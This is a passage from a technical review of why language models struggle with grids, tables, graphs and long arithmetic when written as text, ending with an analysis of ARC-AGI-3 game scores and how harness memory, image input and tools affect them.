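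But a solver that works from the list of connections doesn't need to know that the maze is a flat grid, since the same search would work if every cell were renamed at random. Gemini's 80% therefore shows that it can search a graph, which isn't quite the spatial understanding that Li and colleagues set out to test. To find out whether reading the grid is the obstacle, researchers could ask a model to turn each character grid into a list of connections, and check that list before asking the model for a route.

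### Layouts inferred from random walks

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, removed even the coordinates. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and moved from word to neighbouring word at random. The model saw only the resulting sequence:

```
Hidden layout            What the model sees

oak    lamp   fox        oak lamp drum rope fox lamp oak coin drum ...
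coin   drum   rope
```

Examples of a rule followed the walk. The rule "move one step down", for instance, would pair oak with coin and lamp with drum. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word, such as fox, where the answer is rope. The real grids were 4 by 4 or 5 by 5, and some rules moved two or three steps.

The walk amounts to an edge list, since every two consecutive words are neighbours. The leading models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received walks of 1,500 words. Each of the 40 connections in a 5 by 5 grid would appear about 37 times on average in a walk of that length, so the models had more than enough information. Some of them did fairly well when the words were arranged in a single line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

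When the researchers gave each word's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both scored at or near the maximum, so they could find and apply the rule once they had the layout. Most of the leading models could also continue a walk with a valid next word, so they had some information about which words were neighbours. A hint about the grid's size and the type of rule improved their scores, but they still made mistakes.

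Lepori and colleagues could examine the internal vectors of four smaller open models from the Gemma and OLMo families. As the walk went on, the vectors for neighbouring words became more similar, until they roughly reflected the hidden grid. Yet these models also did badly on the rules. On 4 by 4 grids they got about 40% right at best, while guessing a random neighbour would score 33% on the one-step rule. When the coordinates were stated, some models scored above 75%. Lepori and colleagues call the internal layout "inert" because the models had formed it but largely couldn't use it.

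Whether inferring a layout counts as reading or reasoning depends on how much the text leaves to be worked out. In an ARC grid, one short formula gives the row and column of every token, but no such formula exists for a random walk. A solver has to collect the pairs of neighbours, notice that four words have only two neighbours each and must be the corners, and fit the other words between them. The solver also has to work out from the examples which way is down. Most people would need to do this on paper and would call it a puzzle, so it is closer to reasoning.

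As with Xu's object lists, scores jumped when the researchers supplied a structure that the model otherwise had to recover, but here recovering it required real inference. The jump shows that the model had trouble recovering the structure, but whether that was a reading problem depends on how hard the structure was to recover. The open models' failures are hard to classify as problems of either reading or reasoning, since these models had recovered much of the layout and still couldn't apply a simple rule to it.

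## Distance in the sequence as the explanation

Writing a grid, table or graph as one line pushes related items apart, and many of the failures described so far fit that pattern. GPT-4 solved almost none of the puzzles that Xu's team had turned on their side, and the small models that Ma and colleagues tested did better with whichever order suited the table's shape. Distance between tokens accounts for only some of the results, and researchers have also blamed it for failures that turned out to have other causes.

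### What a distant link requires

Attention can reach any earlier token in one step, so the difficulty is picking the right one. In a grid 30 cells wide, with one token per cell and one per line break, the cell above is 31 tokens back, but the model has to compute that distance from the line breaks.

The model also has to ignore everything in between. Attention weights add up to one, so every other token takes a share. If the right token's score beats each of the other N − 1 scores by a margin Δ, its weight is

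e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1).

For one token to get 90% of the weight, the margin has to be about 5.6 with 31 tokens and about 9.0 with 930, the length of a 30 by 30 grid. The required margin grows slowly, so extra tokens alone are not a severe obstacle. But most tokens in a typical grid are identical background zeros, which the model can tell apart only by position.

That position has to be exact. Rotary encoding combines fast and slow rotations. The fastest normally turns by one radian per token, which separates an offset of 31 from one of 32 but gives almost the same angle for 31 and 75. Slower rotations can separate 31 from 75 but barely change between 31 and 32. A model that combined the fast and slow rotations slightly wrongly would attend to a neighbouring cell. Wen and colleagues saw off-by-one mistakes when Gemini 2.5 Pro described grids.

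Finding a token by its content is different because the model doesn't have to count anything. If a text mentions node 257 twice, the model can use the name in the second mention to find the first.

### Shared neighbours moved apart

Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024), in *Lost-in-Distance*, tested the effect of distance on GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models. They generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes with a 10% chance of an edge between any two, so each node had about 100 neighbours and two nodes shared about ten. The prompt listed the edges of two nodes, and the model had to say how many neighbours they had in common. The researchers grouped the shared neighbours at the start, middle or end of each list. In this small version, brackets mark the shared ones:

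```
Close    257: 12, 80, [31, 64]      462: [31, 64], 95, 7
Far      257: [31, 64], 12, 80      462: 95, 7, [31, 64]
```

In all three text formats tested, accuracy was highest when the two groups were next to each other, even though this put them in the middle of the prompt, where models tend to overlook information. When the first group stayed at the end of its list and the second moved from the start of its list to the end, accuracy fell by up to half. Firooz and colleagues report that accuracy declines by up to six times as distance grows.

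Distance wasn't the only influence, however. In one format, when the first group stood at the very start of the prompt, accuracy rose from 20% to 40% as the second group moved further away, from the middle of the prompt to the end. To separate the two effects, the researchers proposed the formula

F(p₁, p₂) = γ · G(p₁) · G(p₂) · H(d).

F is the accuracy with the two groups at positions p₁ and p₂. G(p) is the accuracy at finding a single edge at position p, which the researchers measured in another test, γ is a constant, and H(d) is the effect of the distance d between the groups. After this correction, distance still changed accuracy by up to a factor of three. Adding H to the formula cut its prediction error in one format from 27 to 15 percentage points. But H has a separate value for each distance, and the researchers checked the formula on the same nine arrangements they had fitted it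 to, so adding H was almost certain to improve the fit.

The prompts averaged about 660 to 1,260 tokens, depending on the format, which is shorter than a 30 by 30 grid with separators. The models also answered in a few tokens, without written steps, although they had to compare about 100 numbers with 100 others. In a harder task with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by 12% between the smallest and largest distances. The smallest distances there ranged up to 219 tokens even in the most compact format, while vertical neighbours in the widest ARC grid are only 31 to 60 tokens apart. The study therefore provides little evidence about links between one row and the next, though it could apply to links between separate grids.

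### Distance, position and length

Later studies disagree about how much distance matters. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) tested nine models and found that they had become less sensitive to the position of information in the prompt but were still sensitive to the spacing between relevant pieces. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, found nearly the opposite when they gave small open models 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed to answer a question. Moving these two from one to five places apart within the same third of the prompt typically changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points.

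Larger distances didn't matter much either. Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.1% when one document was in the first third and the other in the middle, and 29.1% when they were in the first and last thirds, twice as far apart. The position of the worse-placed document mattered more than the distance between the two. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% when both documents were in the first third, 18.7% when both were in the middle, and 21.5% when one was in each.

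The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. In a question such as "Where was the director of this film born?", the first document supplies a name that the model can look for in the second. In the graph task, any number in one list might match any number in the other, so the model has no single item to look for. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models.

Putting text between facts to move them apart also makes the prompt longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from reading errors. They put filler between the information and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

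Two of their other experiments isolate distance and length better:

| Change to the prompt | What grows | Result with 30,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blank spaces before the problem, with information and question side by side | Length only | Accuracy falls by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
| Filler between information and question, hidden from the model's attention | The gap in position numbers | Llama's accuracy at adding three of 50 listed numbers falls from 97% to 47% |

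The first experiment shows that length lowers accuracy even when related items stay together. In the second, the model attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short version, and only the gap between their positions was larger. That experiment is therefore good evidence that distance also matters, despite the paper's title. Du and colleagues attribute both effects to training that leaves models biased towards certain positions.

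Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right with 30,000 blank tokens in the way, although a Claude model lost up to 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. Mistral also did better when it first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from its own copy. Its score on school maths with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reasoning models that write out a maze or grid again before solving it may benefit in the same way.

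An ARC puzzle with three example pairs and a test grid, all 30 by 30, takes about 6,500 tokens at one token per cell. The small models in Du and colleagues' experiments were already losing accuracy at roughly that length. Total length may therefore have contributed to the failures Bober-Irizar observed on large puzzles, even if the distance from one row to the next did not.

Scattering related items can also lower accuracy when the prompt's length stays the same. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen Coder lists of labelled values, with the same number of tokens in every version of a prompt. Accuracy was 17 points higher on average when each group was kept together than when the groups were fully mixed, and it fell by about 5 points each time the number of fragments doubled.

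### The Long Range Arena

The clearest case of a training problem that looked like a limit of transformers also involves flattened images. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced six tests with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, Pathfinder, shows two dots and several dashed curves in a 32 by 32 pixel image, and the model has to decide whether a curve connects the dots. The model receives the pixels as a single sequence of 1,024, so each pixel is 32 places from the one below it. Path-X is the same task at 128 by 128 pixels, so the sequence has 16,384 pixels and each is 128 places from the one below it.

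A standard transformer scored 71.4% on Pathfinder, where guessing would score about 50%. Path-X has the same rule and differs only in its larger grid, as with Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles. On Path-X, the standard transformer and ten variants all did no better than guessing. Tay and colleagues wrote that longer sequences can make training very difficult, but many researchers took the result as a reason to look for a new architecture.

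One such architecture, a state-space model called S4, soon scored 96.35% on Path-X. It reads a sequence u one item at a time and updates a hidden state x, from which it calculates an output y:

xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ  and  yₙ = C xₙ.

Expanding these equations shows that the item k places back contributes C Aᵏ B uₙ₋ₖ to the output, so its weight depends only on k. This suits flattened images of a fixed size, because the pixel above the current one is always the same number of places back and S4 doesn't have to search for it.

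In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the difference came from training. The 2020 tests had deliberately left out pretraining, so every model started from random values and learned only from labelled examples. Amos and colleagues added no data, but first had the models predict pixels in the same training images, then trained them on the task as before.

| Model | Pathfinder | Path-X |
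|---|---|---|
| Transformer, as in 2020 | 71.4% | no better than guessing |
| Same size, pretrained on the task's own images | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Larger transformer with rotary positions | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Same, pretrained on the task's own images | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| S4 | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4, pretrained on the task's own images | 94.9% | 96.9% |

Pretraining alone raised the accuracy of a transformer of the original size from chance to 88% on Path-X. Across all six tests, the larger pretrained transformer averaged 86.2%, compared with 86.1% for the original S4.

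Even without pretraining, the larger transformer with rotary positions scored 84.7% on Path-X, so model size, position encoding or other settings also contributed to the failure in 2020. It did better on Path-X than on Pathfinder, although the pixel below was four times as far away in the sequence. It may have helped that Amos and colleagues, to save computation, split the Path-X sequence into blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each pixel attend only to its own block and adjacent ones, which left fewer pixels to ignore.

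The architecture still made some difference. S4 still led by about 4 points on Path-X, and with pretraining it scored 87.1% on images of 256 by 256 pixels, which required too much computation for the transformer to process.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, got similar results without a separate pretraining stage. When they added easier images to the Pathfinder training set, the score of a transformer with rotary position encoding rose from 67.1% to 96.3%. With the easier images, the worst of three position encodings reached 90.5%, so training mattered far more than the choice of encoding.

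Miralles-González and colleagues also questioned whether the benchmark measures long-range links. They trained networks in which each layer could combine only nearby items. On the two text tests, a reach of two characters in each direction per layer was enough to get at least 98% of the best known score. Pathfinder was the least local task. With a reach of 15 pixels per layer, the network did little better than guessing, and with 30 it scored 72.3%. A row is 32 pixels long, so the score rose only when a layer could reach almost as far as the row above. The hard part therefore seems to have been linking adjacent rows, which the network has to do repeatedly to follow the curve. They didn't have the computing power to test Path-X.

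Eleven designs failed Path-X in 2020. They had all been trained in the same way, so the cause could have been the training rather than an architectural limit, even though so many designs failed. The later transformers succeeded with the same flattened pixels, so the format didn't make the task impossible.

The result may not carry over fully to general language models. The networks in these experiments trained on many images of one fixed size, while a general model gets a few grids whose width can change within a puzzle. Success on Path-X shows that a transformer can learn to follow a line through flattened rows, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar layout from the prompt.

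### Adding and multiplying long numbers

Arithmetic has a similar history, with much shorter sequences. In the usual order, 4997 + 2 = 4999 but 4997 + 3 = 5000. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to produce the 4 or the 5 first, although that choice depends on the last digits of the input. Padding the 3 to 0003 and reversing the digits of each number turns the second sum into 7994 + 3000 = 0005. Each digit of the answer then depends only on the two digits in the same place and a carry from the place before.

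Reversing the digits doesn't show which digits belong together. The 47th digit of one number has to meet the 47th digit of the other, and the offset between them depends on how long the numbers are, just as the offset between vertical neighbours depends on a grid's width. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) solves this with Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's place within its own number:

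```
Digit     7  9  9  4   +   3  0  0  0
Marker    1  2  3  4       1  2  3  4
```

Small transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers of 100 or more digits. During training, the markers started from a random value instead of always from 1, so the models had already seen the higher markers that longer numbers need.

The markers let the model find a digit's partner by a shared label, without counting, but leave matching digits exactly as far apart as before. The main obstacle in these sums was therefore probably alignment, not distance. A model reading a wide table row by row faces much the same problem.

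Multiplication is harder because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, a and b, with the digits reversed. Counting places from zero, digit k of the answer comes from

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from place k − 1,

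where the answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ and the rest is carried. For the fourth digit, the model needs four products directly, plus a carry that depends on six others.

With standard training, a two-layer transformer solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and a 12-layer one did no better. They learned the outer digits of the answer but never the four middle ones from the fourth to the seventh. Two other training methods worked for the two-layer network:

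- **Fading steps:** the training examples first included written calculations, which the researchers removed a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100%.
- **Running sums:** an extra training signal required parts of the network to predict ĉₖ for each digit. The network reached 99%.

The network trained on worked steps that were gradually removed used its first layer to combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier tokens, where the second layer could collect them. Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck before it finds such long-range links. "Long-range" here means that a digit depends on many earlier ones at once. An entire problem, including the answer, takes only about two dozen tokens, which is less than the distance between two vertical neighbours in a 30-wide grid. The same small network could represent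 the solution, so neither the architecture nor the distance prevented it from multiplying.

Bai and colleagues also say scale doesn't help, but they cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% after fine-tuning. That suggests a much larger model can learn most of the task, although their 12-layer network could not.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei puts two binary numbers into a grid in which the cell in row i, column j contains aᵢ × bⱼ. The products then move diagonally, one cell at a time, into the first column, where carries pass from each cell to the next. Each cell's update depends only on the 3 by 3 block around it. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of up to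 6 bits and then multiplied every tested pair correctly, including pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

This result shows how much layout can matter, but part of the calculation is already done in the grid, which contains every product of two bits. The network was also trained on the correct next state at each step. And the layout wasn't enough by itself. Transformers and Mamba, a newer state-space model, learned the single step perfectly from the same grids but scored 0% on longer numbers, because they couldn't repeat the step reliably. Wei therefore treats layout and architecture as a pair that has to match.

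### Failures that distance does not explain

Some changes that increase distance also raise scores. Separators between cells roughly double the distance between vertical neighbours, yet GPT-4 solved more of Xu's easy puzzles with them than without. The separators' benefits, such as making cells easier to count, evidently outweighed the extra distance. GPT-4 also failed many single-row puzzles, even though flattening leaves a single row unchanged.

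In the 16 table shapes that Ma and colleagues tested, doubling either the rows or the columns roughly doubles the average distance from a heading to its value when the table is in row order. But doubling the rows lowered the odds of a correct answer by 20%, while doubling the columns lowered them by 59%. Distance from the heading can't explain that difference. Extra columns also require counting further along each row and can put the known value further from the one the question asks for, so either effect could be the cause.

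Flattening doesn't explain every failure with tables, either. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) examines why models do badly when they have to classify new rows from labelled examples. It rejects one popular explanation, that models can't read down a column in row-by-row text, based on a test in which one of the columns contained the answer. If the explanation were right, models should fail even then.

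The number of steps can matter even when each link is easy to find. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off correctly named a neighbour of a node in a graph 99–100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. Since the models could find single links in the text almost perfectly, their difficulty was in using the result of one lookup to make the next.

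Yet the same three models answered at least 94% of questions correctly when they had to combine up to three facts from the prompt, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. These chains also required one lookup after another, and the prompt included 16 decoy chains. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models were guessing. Whether a model can answer without writing down the steps therefore depends on the material as well as the number of steps.

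## Interactive games: format, memory and tools in ARC-AGI-3

A static ARC puzzle contains a handful of grids, but a game in ARC-AGI-3 produces at least one new grid after every action, so a player may have to keep track of hundreds. Supporters of all three views can cite this benchmark. Banwait argues that models misread the boards. ARC Prize argued that models couldn't turn what they saw into a working theory of the game. Scores have since risen so far that stronger models may no longer have the problem. The experiments also suggest that text grids lower scores by using up the limited space a model has for remembering the game.

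### Frames and actions

The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each action returns a 64 by 64 frame, or several if something moves across the screen. The player can then press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or click a cell. Later levels of a game combine ideas from the earlier ones.

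People see the frames as pictures, while the official software sends models rows of colour numbers. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts a text frame at roughly 4,000 tokens, or about one per cell. A model clicks on an object by giving its coordinates, so misreading its position by one column can waste an action.

### Scoring one level

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. For each level that the model finishes,

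score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median for the people who finished the level. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero.

Suppose people need 20 actions for the third level of a six-level game and a model needs 40. The model's score for the level is (20/40)², or 25%. Levels are weighted by their number, so the third level is worth 3/21 of the game, or 14.3 points out of 100, and the model earns 3.6 of them. With 10 actions, its score for the level would reach the cap of 115%. Even with extra credit, a model that finishes only the first three levels can't score more than 6/21, or 28.6%, for the game.

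Because the ratio is squared, wasted actions lower the score sharply. The official test also stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people do, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, however, so a model can study a frame for any length of time without losing points.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the scoring originally used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline and had a cap of 100%. Changing both raised scores only slightly, so it explains almost none of the increase during 2026.

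### Scores from March to November 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. By November, several models were close to 100%. The scores depend heavily on which of ARC Prize's two harnesses a model uses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's memory features.

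| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard harness come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's results page gives one score per model, apparently the higher one, so Fable's 97.72% is probably its result with Anthropic's memory features. If so, Fable leads with one harness and Astra with the other.

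The two columns are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

Doing well on static grids doesn't guarantee success in the games. Inkling 2 Small solved most of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It can evidently read grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, so its low score must be due to the larger frames, the length of the games or the need to explore.

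### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its record of what it had done earlier.

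OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's reasoning between actions and to replace deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long history so the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The frames were text in both setups, so a better input format can't explain the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score greatly understated how well it could play from the same text. But both settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

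The result also didn't put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the same public games where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, as Han and colleagues calculate from the official results for each game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* suggests otherwise because it compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Both models did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, although ARC Prize calls them harder in its current testing policy.

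Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that the company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

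This rule allows a company to use its own system for remembering a long conversation, but probably not a harness that turns the numbers into a coloured picture, because whoever writes that harness has to know what the numbers stand for.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, and its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The adapter almost certainly didn't replace text with pictures, so such a change in format is very unlikely to explain the rise. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two harnesses differ only in how they manage the history, and models don't have to accept images to take the test. OpenAI's July setup, which relied on the same two memory features, returned only text frames. Astra's notes also refer to colours by number, as in the step `shorten8 to1`, where 8 is the colour of a mechanism in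 the game.

Better memory therefore seems to have caused the jump, and the text format didn't prevent a nearly perfect score. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A model that often mistook one cell for another could hardly have played so efficiently. These frames have more than four times as many cells as the largest static ARC grid, although a player only has to choose an action, not write out a whole grid.

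ARC Prize also varied how much Astra could reason before each action:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, perhaps because there the model had to work out more of the game again each turn. But Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because without it the model put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

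Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, measured on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both harnesses.

### Forgetting and false theories

Poor memory may also explain some failures that looked like weak reasoning. ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a general theory of the game. In the game CD82, for example, Opus had worked out by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then pour.

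A player who forgets its reasoning after every move would make mistakes like this. GPT-5.5 also kept returning to the question of which kind of game it was playing, as one might expect from a model that had to start again each turn. (ARC Prize studied GPT-5.5's reasoning in a separate test mode, because the official runs didn't return it.)

But forgetting can't explain why Opus sometimes held on to a wrong idea. In KA59, it finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing. Opus instead built a new theory on its mistake, that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. It still remembered its theory, so the failure looks like poor reasoning about the evidence.

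The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether the official harness used an older type of connection that lacked memory features the Claude models already had. If it did, forgetting would explain GPT-5.5's failures better than it explains Opus's.

### How text frames fill the history

Text takes up much more of a model's limited history than images do. Han and colleagues estimate that a frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as a 512 by 512 pixel image, which is 13 times fewer. OpenAI notes that its tokenizer uses about one token per character for these grids, so the official limit of 175,000 characters is roughly 175,000 tokens. If frames took up all of that space, it would hold:

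| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per frame | about 4,000 | 308 |
| Frames that fit | about 44 | about 568 |
| Actions that fit, at seven frames each | 6 | 81 |

The last row matters because the official harness sends up to seven frames for an action that sets off an animation.

Across the 25 public games, the human baseline averages 94 actions per level and 685 per game. A model that plays at this pace and receives one text frame per action can see less than half a level, but with images it could see most of the game. When the harness deletes the frame that showed what a switch does, a model that didn't write the rule in its notes has to rediscover it, and each extra action lowers its score.

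In a long game, the input format can thus cause failures even if the model reads every visible cell correctly, because the input may no longer contain the information it needs. In the puzzles and tables discussed earlier, the input always contained the whole problem, so a low score had to come from how the model read it, reasoned about it or wrote its answer.

A full history may reduce a model's score even before the harness deletes anything. OpenAI says that models perform slightly worse when their context is nearly full, and Du and colleagues found in experiments with filler text that length alone can lower accuracy.

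### VISTA, one change at a time

Han and colleagues tested the effect of images with VISTA, a harness that shows the model pictures and stores every past frame. The model can retrieve any of these frames, enlarge part of one, or read the exact colours of its pixels. It can't write or run code. The researchers began with the official software and had GPT-5.6 Sol play the 25 public games after each change:

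| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official, with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 |
| Plus more time and actions | 51.66 |
| Plus one continuous conversation with summaries | 65.82 |
| Plus two files for notes | 70.05 |
| Plus stored frames that the model can retrieve and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Plus exact pixel colours | 99.00 |

Replacing text with images added 34 points, the largest gain from any single change. But in the complete harness, the model did about as well with text grids as with images and needed only slightly more actions, so the gain may not mean that text grids hold models back. The model used 71.9 million tokens per game with text and 30.7 million with images.

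Text seems to have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score mainly by filling the history, which mattered less once the model could look up old frames. If the model had been unable to read the text grids properly, it should have done much worse with them in the complete harness too. Han and colleagues also suspect that part of the 34-point gain came from images using fewer tokens. In the complete harness, halving the maximum context to 100,000 tokens lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so the model no longer depended much on how many frames it could see at once.

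The official score of 13.33 came from OpenAI's API, while the researchers ran all the other setups through Codex, OpenAI's coding software. They therefore treat the official score as an outside reference and compare only the later setups directly with each other. OpenAI's experiment shows that changing the settings can add 25 points even when the text stays the same, so a hidden difference between the API and Codex could account for part of the 34-point difference.

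The test of text in the complete harness also has two weaknesses. Scores were close to 100, which left little room for a difference to appear. Also, if the tool for enlarging old frames still returned pictures in the text version, the model could have used images whenever the text was unclear.

A better test would use images in the official setup but limit the history to about 13,500 tokens, so it held only as many frames as it does with text. If the model still scored about 47, the gain would come from images being easier to read, but if its score fell to about 13, the gain would come from fitting more frames in the history.

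Some of VISTA's results do suggest that models have trouble reading images. Giving the model exact pixel colours added 5 points, although it already had the picture. The researchers also tried the harness on 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines from BabyVision, a test that uses still images and so involves no history to remember. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.2% when the model could enlarge parts of the image and check pixels. The 24-point gain from stored frames therefore probably came partly from looking more closely and partly from better memory.

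The images didn't need to be very detailed. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes about 77 tokens, worked about as well as the standard size, but one of 128 by 128 lowered the score. Drawing the games in three dimensions reduced the score to 84.12 and more than doubled the number of actions the model needed, so a picture can also be a poor format.

With Opus 5, VISTA scored 100.00 and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. The researchers warn that both models were released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

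### Files and programs instead of pictures

Models can also reach almost perfect scores from text if they have the right tools. Han and colleagues list several systems, typically given text grids, in which a model writes a program that simulates the game and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these systems scored between 95.35 and 100.00 on the public games.

A simpler setup may be enough. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saves the current board in one text file and adds it to a history of the game in another. Opus 5 could search both files with ordinary command-line tools and saw no images. Strands Agents, which makes the software, reports a score of 99.95%.

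VISTA and this harness use opposite formats, but both keep every frame outside the model's context and let the model retrieve what it needs. This suggests that access to past frames matters more than whether they are text or images. The tools may also have helped because a file search can find a cell exactly and a program can plan a route. High scores with such tools therefore don't show that the model could have located every cell by reading the text alone.

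### Banwait's case for perception

Banwait gives perception a larger role. The trial described earlier, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better with a picture than with text, used the first level of the game LS20. The model finished in 12 actions with an added description of the board's structure, and in 6 when it could also write search programs, compared with a human baseline of about 10.

Luck could have had a large influence on the result, since there was only one trial on one easy level. VISTA's results don't suggest that pictures make LS20 easy for every model. LS20 was the only game on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 100 with that harness, and the model needed 1,135 actions, compared with 776 for people.

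In another test, on a harder level of LS20, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions when a briefing explained the objects and how they worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan and had only misperceived the board. But the briefing gave the model rules that players are supposed to discover themselves. The test shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but gives little evidence of whether it had failed to see the objects or failed to work out what they did.

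Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, writes its own briefings. Ordinary code finds the objects in each frame and calculates facts about them, such as which ones the player can reach and which have the same shape. It also guesses what the objects are for. For the first frame of LS20, the briefing includes these lines, shortened here:

```
MEASURED   obj 6: reachable in 6 steps
GUESSES    obj 10 = YOU (80%)
           obj 4 = GOAL (75%)
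           obj 15 = MOVES LEFT (75%)
```

To compare ways of presenting a board, Banwait wrote an answer key for the opening frames of two games, with up to 28 points for identifying things like the player, the goal, the gauges and a winning plan.

| Presentation | Points out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Text grid with lists of colours and objects | 3 |
| Redrawn map | 8 |
| Calculated facts about space | 15 |
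| Guessed roles | 20 |
| Map, facts and guesses together | 25 |

The best-scoring presentations named the player and the goal, which is much of what the answer key rewarded. The redrawn map, which mainly changed how the board looked, scored only 8. Banwait also knew which presentation each result came from when scoring the results. This test is therefore better evidence that hints help than that models can't read text grids.

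The guesses were less accurate on the 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the briefings. The code reconstructed the grid perfectly in all 23, but the guesses identified the player correctly in 6 of 14 games and the gauge for remaining moves in 10 of 20. Sarbloh therefore presents roles only as guesses, each with an action that can test it.

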